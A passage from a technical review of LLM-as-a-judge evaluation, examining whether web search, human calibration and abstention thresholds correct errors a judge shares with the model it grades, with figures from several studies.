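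One of their examples shows why a stronger model does not close this gap. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the retrieved passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

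This setting favours the argument. The labels record whether a claim agrees with its source, so the source is right by definition, which satisfies the second condition. A judge searching the web must first find the right document. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

### Search and memory compared with human votes

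Badshah and colleagues made the comparison with real searches. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge answers from all three models, first without search and then with SAGE's three rounds of search, and compared the verdicts with the human majority vote. The table gives Cohen's kappa on AmbigQA without and with search.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemini as judge |
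|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 → 0.57 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 → 0.60 | 0.38 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Gemini | 0.20 → 0.64 | 0.35 → 0.75 | 0.26 → 0.67 |

Search improved agreement for every pair on both AmbigQA and HotpotQA. The average kappa over the nine pairs rose from 0.36 to 0.72 on AmbigQA and from 0.27 to 0.59 on HotpotQA.

The closed-book judges were mainly too lenient. For instance, they accepted Erica Campbell in the *Half & Half* example. On AmbigQA, a GPT-4 judge that had the answer key passed 63% to 67% of each subject's answers. The closed-book judges passed 74% to 88%, and the same judges with search passed 63% to 70%.

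A judge's leniency may have a cause other than shared beliefs, though. Badshah and colleagues suggest that a closed-book judge accepts claims at face value even when it has learned the correct answer. The result they cite is a poor illustration because GPT-4o-mini is judging its own answers, so subject and judge have the same knowledge. But if the explanation holds for other pairs, search corrects this uncritical acceptance as well as false beliefs.

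Their tests of other closed-book methods suggest that it is. These tests all used answers from GPT-4o-mini, for which the ordinary closed-book judge had a kappa of 0.38 on both datasets. Taking the majority of ten verdicts from the same judge raised kappa to 0.52 on AmbigQA and 0.49 on HotpotQA. Repeating the question cannot remove an error that the model makes consistently, so this gain must have come from averaging out noise or from a change in the prompt. A vote among three different models reached 0.61 and 0.53, and the difference between these results and those of a single web search is small enough to be due to chance. Only the full three-round procedure was clearly better than the vote on both datasets.

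### When a model judges its own answers

A model that judges its own answers has the same memorized information as the subject, so shared errors should be most common there. Gemini's results on AmbigQA fit this prediction well. Without search, its kappa was 0.58 and 0.57 on the other two models' answers but only 0.26 on its own. With search, kappa rose to 0.66 and 0.91 on the other models' answers and to 0.67 on its own.

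Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Gemini's lower kappa on its own answers. Without search, Gemini's kappa was about 0.32 lower on its own answers than on the rest, while the other two judges' kappas were only about 0.04 lower on Gemini's answers. That difference of 0.28 is hard to attribute to chance. With search, the difference was 0.09, which could easily be chance. The pass rates also point to false accepts. Without search, Gemini passed 85% of its own answers, while the GPT-4 judge with the answer key passed 67%. With search, Gemini also passed 67%.

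This result is the best evidence in the SAGE experiments that search removes shared errors, but it is only one of six. On HotpotQA, Gemini's kappa without search was 0.35 and 0.36 on the other models' answers and 0.27 on its own, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With search, it was 0.53 and 0.68 on the others' answers and 0.59 on its own. GPT-3.5 showed no meaningful gap on either dataset. GPT-4o-mini showed none on AmbigQA, and on HotpotQA it agreed with people more about its own answers (0.38) than about the others' (0.26 and 0.27).

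Without search, GPT-3.5 passed 81% of its own answers on AmbigQA, 88% of GPT-4o-mini's and 86% of Gemini's. Badshah and colleagues see the 81% as a bias towards its own answers, but GPT-3.5 was lenient towards all three models and slightly less lenient towards itself. Even Gemini's large gap might come from a preference for its own style of reasoning. A judge with that preference would pass too many of its own answers without sharing any particular false belief, and retrieved evidence might correct the preference too.

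The small samples (300 questions per dataset) also limit these results, as do the old models, since current judges may share fewer false beliefs with their subjects. The annotators worked with the answer key, so their labels may repeat its mistakes. They could also consult search engines when unsure. If they and the judge read the same mistaken page, their agreement would count in the judge's favour, so these labels are a weak test of the second condition.

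The team's review of 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human vote is more informative about how the conditions fail. In 32% of them, the judge had accurate evidence and reasoned badly about it. In 13%, the evidence was inconclusive and the judge fell back on its memory. Incomplete evidence accounted for 15%, conflicting evidence for 7%, and a misunderstanding of the question for 23%. (The published percentages add up to 90.)

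The judge's bad reasoning is harmless to the argument only if it is unrelated to the subject's mistakes, and one published case raises doubts that it is. A subject answered that Guglielmo Marconi was the first to communicate by wireless telegraphy. According to the evidence, he had the first practical system, but others, including Jagadish Chandra Bose, may have given earlier demonstrations. The judge passed the answer anyway. Training that taught both models the popular account of Marconi would incline the subject to give this answer and the judge to read "first practical system" as "first".

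### Better evidence or better instructions?

A judge with search also follows more steps and longer instructions than a closed-book judge, which may make it more accurate regardless of what the search returns. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested judges with and without tools under several prompts, which helps separate this effect from the effect of the search results.

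Their judges see two responses to the same request and choose the better one, so guessing would score 50%. A language model first selects the tools that suit the responses. One tool is a version of SAFE, which checks claims by searching the web. The other two run code, one to test programs and the other to check calculations. The model then reads the results and chooses a response. If no tool seems useful, the system passes the pair to an ordinary judge.

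For long factual answers, the team had GPT-4o-mini write two responses to each of 100 requests, then added one to three factual errors by hand to one response in each pair. When told only to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose the more accurate response 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. But it reached 78% without tools when given ArenaHard, a longer prompt that tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. The program also extracted the verdict differently in the ArenaHard setup. Adding tools to the ArenaHard judge raised its accuracy only to 80%, and a two-point gain on 100 pairs could be due to chance.

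Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps, and its accuracy did not notably improve on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also failed to follow the required output format on many pairs, leaving them without a usable verdict.

The jump from 63% to 78% shows that an evaluator should try a better prompt before paying for searches. It is weaker evidence against the search argument than it appears, because the team made up the errors and the judge had no particular tendency to make them itself. If the judge writes its own answer first, it will often produce the correct name or date and detect that one response differs. If it shared the subject's error, it would probably write the same mistake and find a match. The 18-point gain from search has the same limitation, since it also comes from made-up errors that neither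 model was prone to make.

Two of the team's other datasets come closer to testing for shared errors, although they involve running code instead of searching the web. One contains 116 mathematical word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each problem is paired with the correct answer and GPT-4o's wrong one, so GPT-4o as judge had to reject its own mistake. Accuracy with the tools stayed around 56%, and the ArenaHard judge without tools did better than every version with them.

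The other dataset pairs correct solutions to 310 competition programming problems with faulty ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges preferred the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models may favour text resembling their own, though the human and machine solutions also differed in style. With tools, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 38% to 72% for the ArenaHard judge.

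The third condition may explain why the tools worked for programs and not for word problems. A program that crashes or prints the wrong number needs little interpretation. To check a word problem, the judge must first turn the words into a calculation, and if it misunderstands them the same way it did when it answered, the code will correctly carry out the wrong calculation. Web evidence can resemble either case. A population table needs almost as little interpretation as a crash, but SAGE could not have learned from any page which opening of the Royal Liverpool Hospital the question referred to.

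### Which items search can help with

In *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), giving the judge web search made almost no difference. The benchmark tests models that listen to a recording and answer questions about it. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, labels each response as grounded or hallucinated, meaning that it presents unsupported information as fact. Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 responses for comparison. The team then added to the judge in stages, first a rubric for each question, then six examples with human labels, then web search, and finally a revised prompt.

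The rubric improved agreement with people the most, and the examples and the revised prompt also helped. Search changed agreement very little. The finished judge had a kappa of 0.797, which was 0.08 below the kappa between people, and it matched the human label on 90.1% of the responses, which was 4.2 percentage points below the rate between people.

The benchmark's questions explain most of this. Half of them concern what can be heard in the recording, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell, and the team enabled search only for the other half. Many questions in that half have no answer on the web. Some are about who recorded a clip of shattering glass and with which microphone. Others cite an invented book, the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", and the judge should fail any response that reports what the book contains. The team instructed the judge in its prompt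 not to search in such cases. The judge also has nothing to look up when a model declines to answer, as Qwen2.5-Omni did on roughly three quarters of the knowledge questions about sound and speech.

The design of the comparison also left search with little to add. The team introduced it after the rubrics, which already contained relevant facts. They had revised the rubrics and prompts by studying disagreements on the labelled responses, which probably made those parts look somewhat better than they would on new data. The judge's prompt also lets it fail an answer it believes is wrong even if the search results do not settle the matter, so it still decides some verdicts from memory. The annotators worked from the recording, its description and the rubric. If they accepted a wrong fact without looking it up, a judge that corrected it from the web would have agreed with them less.

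Soi and colleagues therefore give good reason not to expect search to improve every judge, but little evidence about false beliefs that the judge shares with the subject. Search can help when the answer makes a definite claim about the world, some page settles that claim, and the judge would otherwise get it wrong.

SAGE's results on two other datasets show why that last requirement matters. These answers had no human labels, so Badshah and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of the GPT-4 judge that had the answer key. On FreshQA, which asks about recent events, search raised average agreement over the nine pairs from 64% to 80%. On TriviaQA, which covers general trivia, search raised it only from 82% to 84%, and with Gemini as the judge, agreement fell slightly for two of the three subjects.

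Old misconceptions are a harder test than recent events, since many pages may still repeat them. Findeis and colleagues tested their tools on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a misconception. The tools improved accuracy only slightly because the judges already did very well without them. Language models may have since learned to reject misconceptions famous enough to appear in a benchmark. To test whether search corrects shared false beliefs, evaluators need falsehoods that the judge accepts without search.

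## The case that judge and subject still go wrong together

Even if search corrected every false belief a judge held, the judge could still pass a wrong answer because it shares other flaws with the subject. Both models may misread a sentence in the same way or favour the same kind of writing. Researchers who doubt that search makes a judge independent cite evidence that models' mistakes coincide, but that evidence often does not distinguish between shared false beliefs, misreadings and preferences.

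### Beliefs, readings and style

An evaluator asks the subject when India overtook China in population. The subject answers 2022, but the correct year, by the UN's estimate, is 2023. If the judge and the subject both learned the wrong year in training, they share a false belief. A web page that clearly states the correct year will correct the judge if the judge relies on the page over its memory, which judges do not always do.

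Suppose the judge's search returns this sentence: "In July 2022 the UN projected that India would overtake China the following year." A careless reader will think India overtook China in 2022. If the subject got its answer by misreading a sentence like this, the judge may well make the same mistake. In that case the search has not helped, even though it found the right evidence. Another search would help only if it found a plainer sentence.

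A judge may also pass the answer because it favors the subject's writing style. The wrong year might appear in a confident, tidy paragraph like those the judge itself writes. The effect on the score is similar to that of a shared error, since the judge passes more wrong answers from models that resemble it. Strictly, though, the error is not shared, because the judge never makes the subject's mistake. A search gives the judge a reason to fail the answer, but the bias toward that style remains and can still decide a close case.

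In the earlier formula for false accepts, a shared belief is the term *s* and a misreading is the term *r*.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* contains the largest measurement of how often models agree when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards: Hugging Face's, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, where 71 models had answered 14,042.

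When two models on HELM both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face the average was 42.3%, and random choices would match 12.7% of the time because most of the questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choices would.

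A regression then related each pair's agreement to what the two models had in common and how accurate they were. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more than two average models did, by about 13.5 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. The HELM difference is six times the effect of sharing a company.

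An evaluator who picks a judge from another company gains less independence than they might expect, and a particular pair of models can share almost all their errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, both missed about 22% of HELM's questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those.

Agreement above chance is easy to reach, because the chance baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. People who write multiple-choice questions usually include a plausible wrong option, and any two test-takers will tend to choose it. That explains some of the agreement without any common training, but the evaluator still has a problem, since a tempting mistake misleads both the subject and the judge. Errors in the answer key are a more serious complication. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are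 counted as sharing a mistake. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent mistakes that come from errors in the key, so bad labels may account for part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

### What overlapping mistakes do to a score

*Correlated Errors* also used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key for all the other models. These judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. A short derivation shows why.

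The judge passes an answer if it matches its own. That happens when both models are right, and also when both are wrong in the same way. Let *g* be the both-wrong agreement:

judged score = P(both right) + P(both wrong) × g

true score = P(both right) + P(subject right, judge wrong)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the inflation:

inflation = P(both wrong) × g − P(subject right, judge wrong)

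In an invented example with 1,000 items, the subject is right on 70%, the judge is right on 80%, and their both-wrong agreement is 0.6. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of the items (0.3 × 0.2). Suppose instead that their mistakes overlap and both are wrong on 15%.

| Items | Overlapping mistakes | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 560 |
| Subject right, judge wrong | 50 | 140 |
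| Subject wrong, judge right | 150 | 240 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | 24 |
| Passed by the judge | 740 | 596 |

The subject's true score is 70%. The judge gives it 74.0% if their mistakes overlap, which is 4 points too high, and 59.6% if their mistakes are independent, which is 10.4 points too low. The score is wrong even if the mistakes are independent, but two equally accurate subjects could end up 14.4 points apart if only one shares the judge's mistakes.

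Every item that the judge gets wrong is one that the subject gets either right or wrong, so the formula can also be written as

inflation = P(both wrong) × (1 + g) − P(judge wrong)

A weak subject gets many items wrong, probably including most of those the judge gets wrong, so the first term is large. A strong subject makes few mistakes that the judge could share, and the judge marks its answer wrong whenever the subject is right and the judge is wrong. With the numbers above, the two terms balance when both models are wrong on 12.5% of the items. A subject with 90% accuracy is wrong on only 10%, so its score is at least 4 points too low.

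The same formula applies after a search if the judge's "answer" is whatever it concludes from the pages it finds. Suppose search raises the judge's accuracy from 80% to 92% in the overlapping case, by correcting all 50 items that only the judge had missed and 70 of the 150 that both had missed. The judge is now wrong on 80 items, all of which the subject also missed, and the two give the same wrong answer on 48. The judge passes 748 answers, so the inflation has grown from 4 points to 4.8 even though the judge is much more accurate. This is an extreme case, since search is unlikely to correct every mistake that only the judge made. But an evaluator can infer little about a judge's bias from its overall accuracy without also knowing where its remaining mistakes fall.

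The derivation assumes that the judge works out its own answer and compares it with the subject's. A judge that starts from the subject's answer may accept a claim that it would not have made itself, and the formula does not count those false accepts.

### Why similar models get higher marks

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that do read the subject's answer. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. Theirs, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it corrects for the agreement that the two models' accuracy alone would produce:

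κₚ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions and based on the probability that each model gives to each option. E is the same quantity for two models that are just as accurate but spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and *v* is the chance that two random wrong choices coincide, then

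E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)v

For example, two models that are each 50% accurate on ten-option questions would agree on 27.8% of them by chance (0.25 + 0.25 × 1/9). If they actually agree on 60%, κₚ is about 0.45.

The team gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge and reasoning benchmark, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong using only the knowledge stored in their weights.

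All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B rated the less accurate of two models higher. It passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51% respectively.

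The inflation formula predicts this pattern when judge and subject share beliefs, but style could also produce it. Models that make similar mistakes may also write alike, and the judges saw full written answers. Goel and colleagues raise the possibility that similar taste in writing affects a judge's marks, and they stress that they have shown only a correlation. An experiment that rewrote each answer in another model's style without changing its claims would separate the two explanations.

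Style cannot explain every result, however. The judges in *Correlated Errors* favoured models from their own company even though the procedure compared only the chosen options, not any prose. The evidence for a purely stylistic preference is weaker. Findeis and colleagues' programming problems and Gemini's verdicts on its own answers suggest one, but these results have other possible explanations.

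Goel and colleagues also looked at whether the problem is growing. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The finding agrees with *Correlated Errors*, but both papers used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

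### When the text is already in front of the judge

All of these results come from models that answered or judged from memory. A search-grounded judge instead ends by deciding whether a passage supports a claim, and models make many mistakes at this too. Even when given the source document, the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested had F1 scores of only 0.34 to 0.48 for flagging errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested whether different models misread the same passages by giving nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of short texts. Each model had to say whether the first text in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The UN projected in 2022 that India would overtake China" neither implies nor contradicts "India overtook China in 2022". The task requires no outside facts, so there is nothing to search for. A hundred people had labelled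 each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's.

The paper expresses the overlap in mistakes as a number of *effective votes*. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges provide nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if they all err on the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. For two models, such as a subject and a judge that read the same page, the formula gives 1.44.

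Unanimity was weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, whereas roughly 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had erred independently. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation between judges was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, which is discouraging for search-grounded designs such as SAGE that rely on written reflection to catch misreadings.

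Some of these errors come from ambiguous labels. The paper uses equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and a judge that sides with a large minority has not clearly made a mistake. But ambiguity does not explain all of the errors, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Ten human labels drawn at random for each pair provided an estimated 5.79 effective votes.

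Shared misreading can lower a subject's score as well as raise it. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of pairs. A fact-checker that sees contradictions where there are none wrongly rejects claims.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked whether a judge built differently would make different mistakes. They tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text. They also tested three low-cost language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five judged the same essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human ratings.

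They then took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven sets of graded criteria, 84 in all, and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. The rate expected by chance was 50.3%, estimated from how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. On the Decider's most confident mistakes, the language models repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% expected by chance. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answers 94.8% of the time.

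The result is weaker evidence for shared misreading than it looks, because people had often disagreed about these items too. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items that split the raters. The criteria may also have left out conventions that the raters followed. Human raters placed 36.3% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, whereas Jev and the three language models each placed at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch list unstated conventions, overly literal reading and common training as possible causes, and say that they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Common training could be a cause for the Decider, because its developers fine-tuned it partly on labels from a close relative of one of the language models.

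Both papers compare judges with other judges. Their results make it plausible that a subject that consults sources will misread the same passages as its judge, but do not test this. The reassuring result from *Eval-Pair Matrix* comes closest to a test, but it is based on induced errors, and there was no special reason to expect the judges to repeat those.

### Whether the best judges fail on the same items

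Evaluators usually pick the most accurate judge they can afford, so the overlap between leading models' errors is especially important. Two papers from 2026 give different impressions of it.

The more pessimistic paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), gave judges pairs of responses and asked which was better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for this task, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three provide 1.41 effective votes. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

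Strong models might fail together because they fail only on the hardest items. The team used small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the average correlation among the six leading models they tested hardly changed on RewardBench. This does not fully rule out difficulty as an explanation, because an item can be hard for strong models without being hard for weak ones. The team also tested whether preference training makes judges more alike. It slightly lowered the correlation among six small judges, but the training was very brief.

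Pairs of one leading model and one small model had an average error correlation of only 0.07, which suggests that a judge and subject of very different ability make mistakes more independently. At these accuracies, that correlation still implies that the small model repeats roughly 43% of the leading model's errors, compared with 34% if their errors were independent.

These tasks depend more on taste and judgement than on facts. A judge can prefer the worse response because of its style, its length or a mistaken belief, and the correlation combines errors from all these causes. Hossain and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other tasks.

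The more encouraging evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026). Their judges checked whether a long research report or the record of a coding session met a written requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had balanced accuracies of 91% to 95% on the reports and 85% to 89% on the coding sessions. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions. Peng, Qi and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low and take it as a sign that the models fail in different ways.

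Those figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose that overlap is the number of errors two judges share divided by the number that either makes. If two judges each err independently on 20% of items, both are wrong on 4% and at least one is wrong on 36%, so their overlap is 11%. Chance overlap is lower for more accurate judges. If the balanced accuracies are close to ordinary accuracies, independent errors would give these three models an overlap of about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding sessions. The observed figures are three to four times higher.

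On the same assumptions, a second judge would repeat about 28% of the first judge's errors on the reports and 34% on the coding sessions, and would catch the rest. The error correlations are roughly 0.22 and 0.24, less than half of what Hossain and colleagues found among leading models. The two papers therefore differ in how strongly errors correlate, but neither shows that they are independent.

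Cleaner labels may explain part of the difference. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. Two groups then labelled every remaining item separately, and the team resolved disagreements by rechecking the evidence. When a label is wrong or disputable, good judges will often give the same defensible verdict and be marked wrong together, so removing such labels reduces the apparent overlap in their errors. For an evaluator whose items are ambiguous, the higher correlations may be the better guide.

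Differences in strictness also lower the overlap. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 tended to apply conditions that were not in the requirement, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge's mistakes are mostly false rejects and a lenient judge's are mostly false accepts, and these two errors cannot occur on the same item. A strict judge and a lenient one can therefore share few errors, even if two lenient judges accept many of the same wrong answers. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both became lenient and often accepted partial reasoning or near matches. Their overlap in false accepts could be well above the 16.1% average, which combines both kinds of error across all three models.

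## The case for calibrating the judge against human labels

An evaluator may not need to know why a judge makes mistakes. People can label a sample of answers, and the evaluator can count how often the judge is wrong on it, then either discard the judge's least reliable verdicts or correct the total score. Accepting a wrong answer counts as the same error whether the judge shares the evaluated model's false belief or relied on an outdated web page.

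Calibrating the judge against human labels assumes that it errs as often on later answers as it did on the labelled sample. Errors shared with the model under evaluation could make this assumption false, because the judge's error rate would then depend on which model it is judging.

### A judge that can abstain

The team that built SAGE describes the most developed version of this idea for factual questions in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The judge goes through up to three steps for each answer:

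1. The judge rules from parametric knowledge alone. If its uncertainty is no higher than a first threshold, the system keeps the verdict.
2. Otherwise, the program searches Google for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge rules again. If its uncertainty is now no higher than a second threshold, the system keeps the new verdict.
3. Otherwise, the judge abstains and the item goes to a person.

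The measure of uncertainty is *predictive entropy*. The judge's verdict is a single word, "True" or "False". If the model gives "True" a probability of p, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. It measures how strongly the model favours one verdict, not how likely that verdict is to be right. Computing it also requires the model's token probabilities, and the team leaves judges whose probabilities are unavailable to future work.

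The team sets the thresholds to limit the *false discovery rate*, the share of kept verdicts that are wrong. Failing a right answer counts as much as passing a wrong one.

The error rate in a labelled sample can be low by luck, so the team uses the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, a cautious estimate of how high the true rate might be. Suppose that the true error rate is R and the sample contains m kept verdicts. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − R)^m. The 95% bound is the value of R at which this chance falls to 5%:

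R = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With no errors in 59 verdicts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 4.95%. One error in the 59 would raise the bound to about 7.8%, and an evaluator would then need 93 verdicts with only that one error to bring it back below 5%.

The program tries every pair of thresholds that the sample allows. For each pair, it counts the verdicts kept and the errors among them, then computes the bound. It picks the pair that keeps the most verdicts among those whose bound is within the limit.

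This procedure counts shared errors like any others. If the judge is often confident about falsehoods it shares with the subject, its low-entropy verdicts will include errors. The program must then lower the first threshold, which sends more answers to the search step.

### How many verdicts the system keeps

The team tested four small judges (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B) on answers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and repeated the test 100 times, each time calibrating on a random half of the questions and testing on the rest. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts that the system kept when the error limit was 20%.

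| Dataset | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Coverage without search | Coverage with search step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |

The rise in coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open overstates how much the judge improved. With search, the judge was wrong on about 21% of all answers, just over the 20% limit, so the system had to discard only its most doubtful verdicts. Coverage falls quickly under stricter limits. With a 10% limit, the system kept 2% of verdicts on NQ-Open. With a 5% limit, it kept none on NQ-Open and 12% on TriviaQA. An evaluator comparing subjects a few points apart would need a limit well below 20%.

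Better measures of uncertainty can increase coverage. Training an add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdicts were correct raised coverage on HotpotQA at the 10% limit from 4% to 44%.

The accuracy figures are also relevant to whether search removes shared errors. Without search, Llama-3.1-8B was 6 to 24 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B at judging Qwen3-8B's answers. On answers from Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 6 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B to 3 points more accurate. With search, the two judges were within 3 points of each other on every dataset for both subjects. This pattern would be expected if each judge shares false beliefs with models in its own family and search corrects them. But it could also arise if Qwen3-8B is the more lenient judge, because leniency lowers accuracy more when the subject is often wrong. The team does not report how many answers each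 judge passed.

One published example is clearly a shared error. Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Qwen3-14B, judging without search, accepted the answer and called it "a well-documented fact". It rejected the answer after reading search results that named Johnny Depp. But in normal use, the system would have kept the wrong verdict without searching if Qwen3-14B's entropy on this item was low.

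A control experiment on HotpotQA raises doubts about how much of the gain in coverage came from the evidence. Coverage at the 20% limit was 5% without the second step, 57% when the team ran that step with the evidence left blank, and 74% with real search results, so most of the gain appeared without any evidence. In their discussion, the team writes that controls without retrieval reached at most 7%, which contradicts the 57% in their results. The second prompt may make the judge more inclined to answer "False" when it sees no support, which would improve its accuracy if most of the subject's answers were wrong. The team did not report this control for NQ-Open.

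Search increased the judge's uncertainty on 14% of items in PopQA, 20% in TriviaQA, 28% in NQ-Open and 29% in HotpotQA. The team says that the second threshold sends these items to abstention, but this cannot be true in general, because at the 20% limit the system abstained on almost no items in TriviaQA and PopQA. Greater uncertainty is not always bad, since a judge's confidence in a false claim should fall when it reads a page that contradicts the claim.

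Search results change over time, so the team repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. On average, slightly fewer than two of the three pages per question were the same as before. The team applied the old thresholds to verdicts based on the new pages. At the 20% limit, the error rate fell from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA, while coverage changed by at most 2 points.

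This is good evidence that thresholds can remain valid despite ordinary turnover in search results. It is weaker evidence for ambiguous labels, because most trivia answers don't change in three months and the team used the same answer keys both times. A harder test would use facts that change between calibration and use.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. The method is meant to use human labels, but in the main experiments Qwen2.5-7B labelled each answer by comparing it with the answer key. Three of the four judges and one of the two models under evaluation are Qwen3 models. If Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3 judge misread an answer in the same way, the experiment counts the judge's mistake as a correct verdict. The answer key makes such mistakes less likely, and the Llama judge did as well as the Qwen judges on Qwen3-8B's NQ-Open answers, with 83% coverage,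 so any favouritism there was probably small.

But coverage on NQ-Open depends heavily on the labels. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 20% limit, coverage was 81% with Qwen2.5's labels and 11% with labels based on an exact match to the answer key. The team attributes the gap to exact matching, which rejects correct answers that use different words. That is plausible, but measuring how much of the gap comes from Qwen2.5's mistakes would require a human-checked sample.

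The search over thresholds causes a second problem, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. With 1,000 calibration items, the program may test up to a million pairs, and some will meet the limit by luck. The team therefore also reports results with a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, it takes 76 error-free verdicts to show that the error rate is below 20%, compared with 14 for a single pair.

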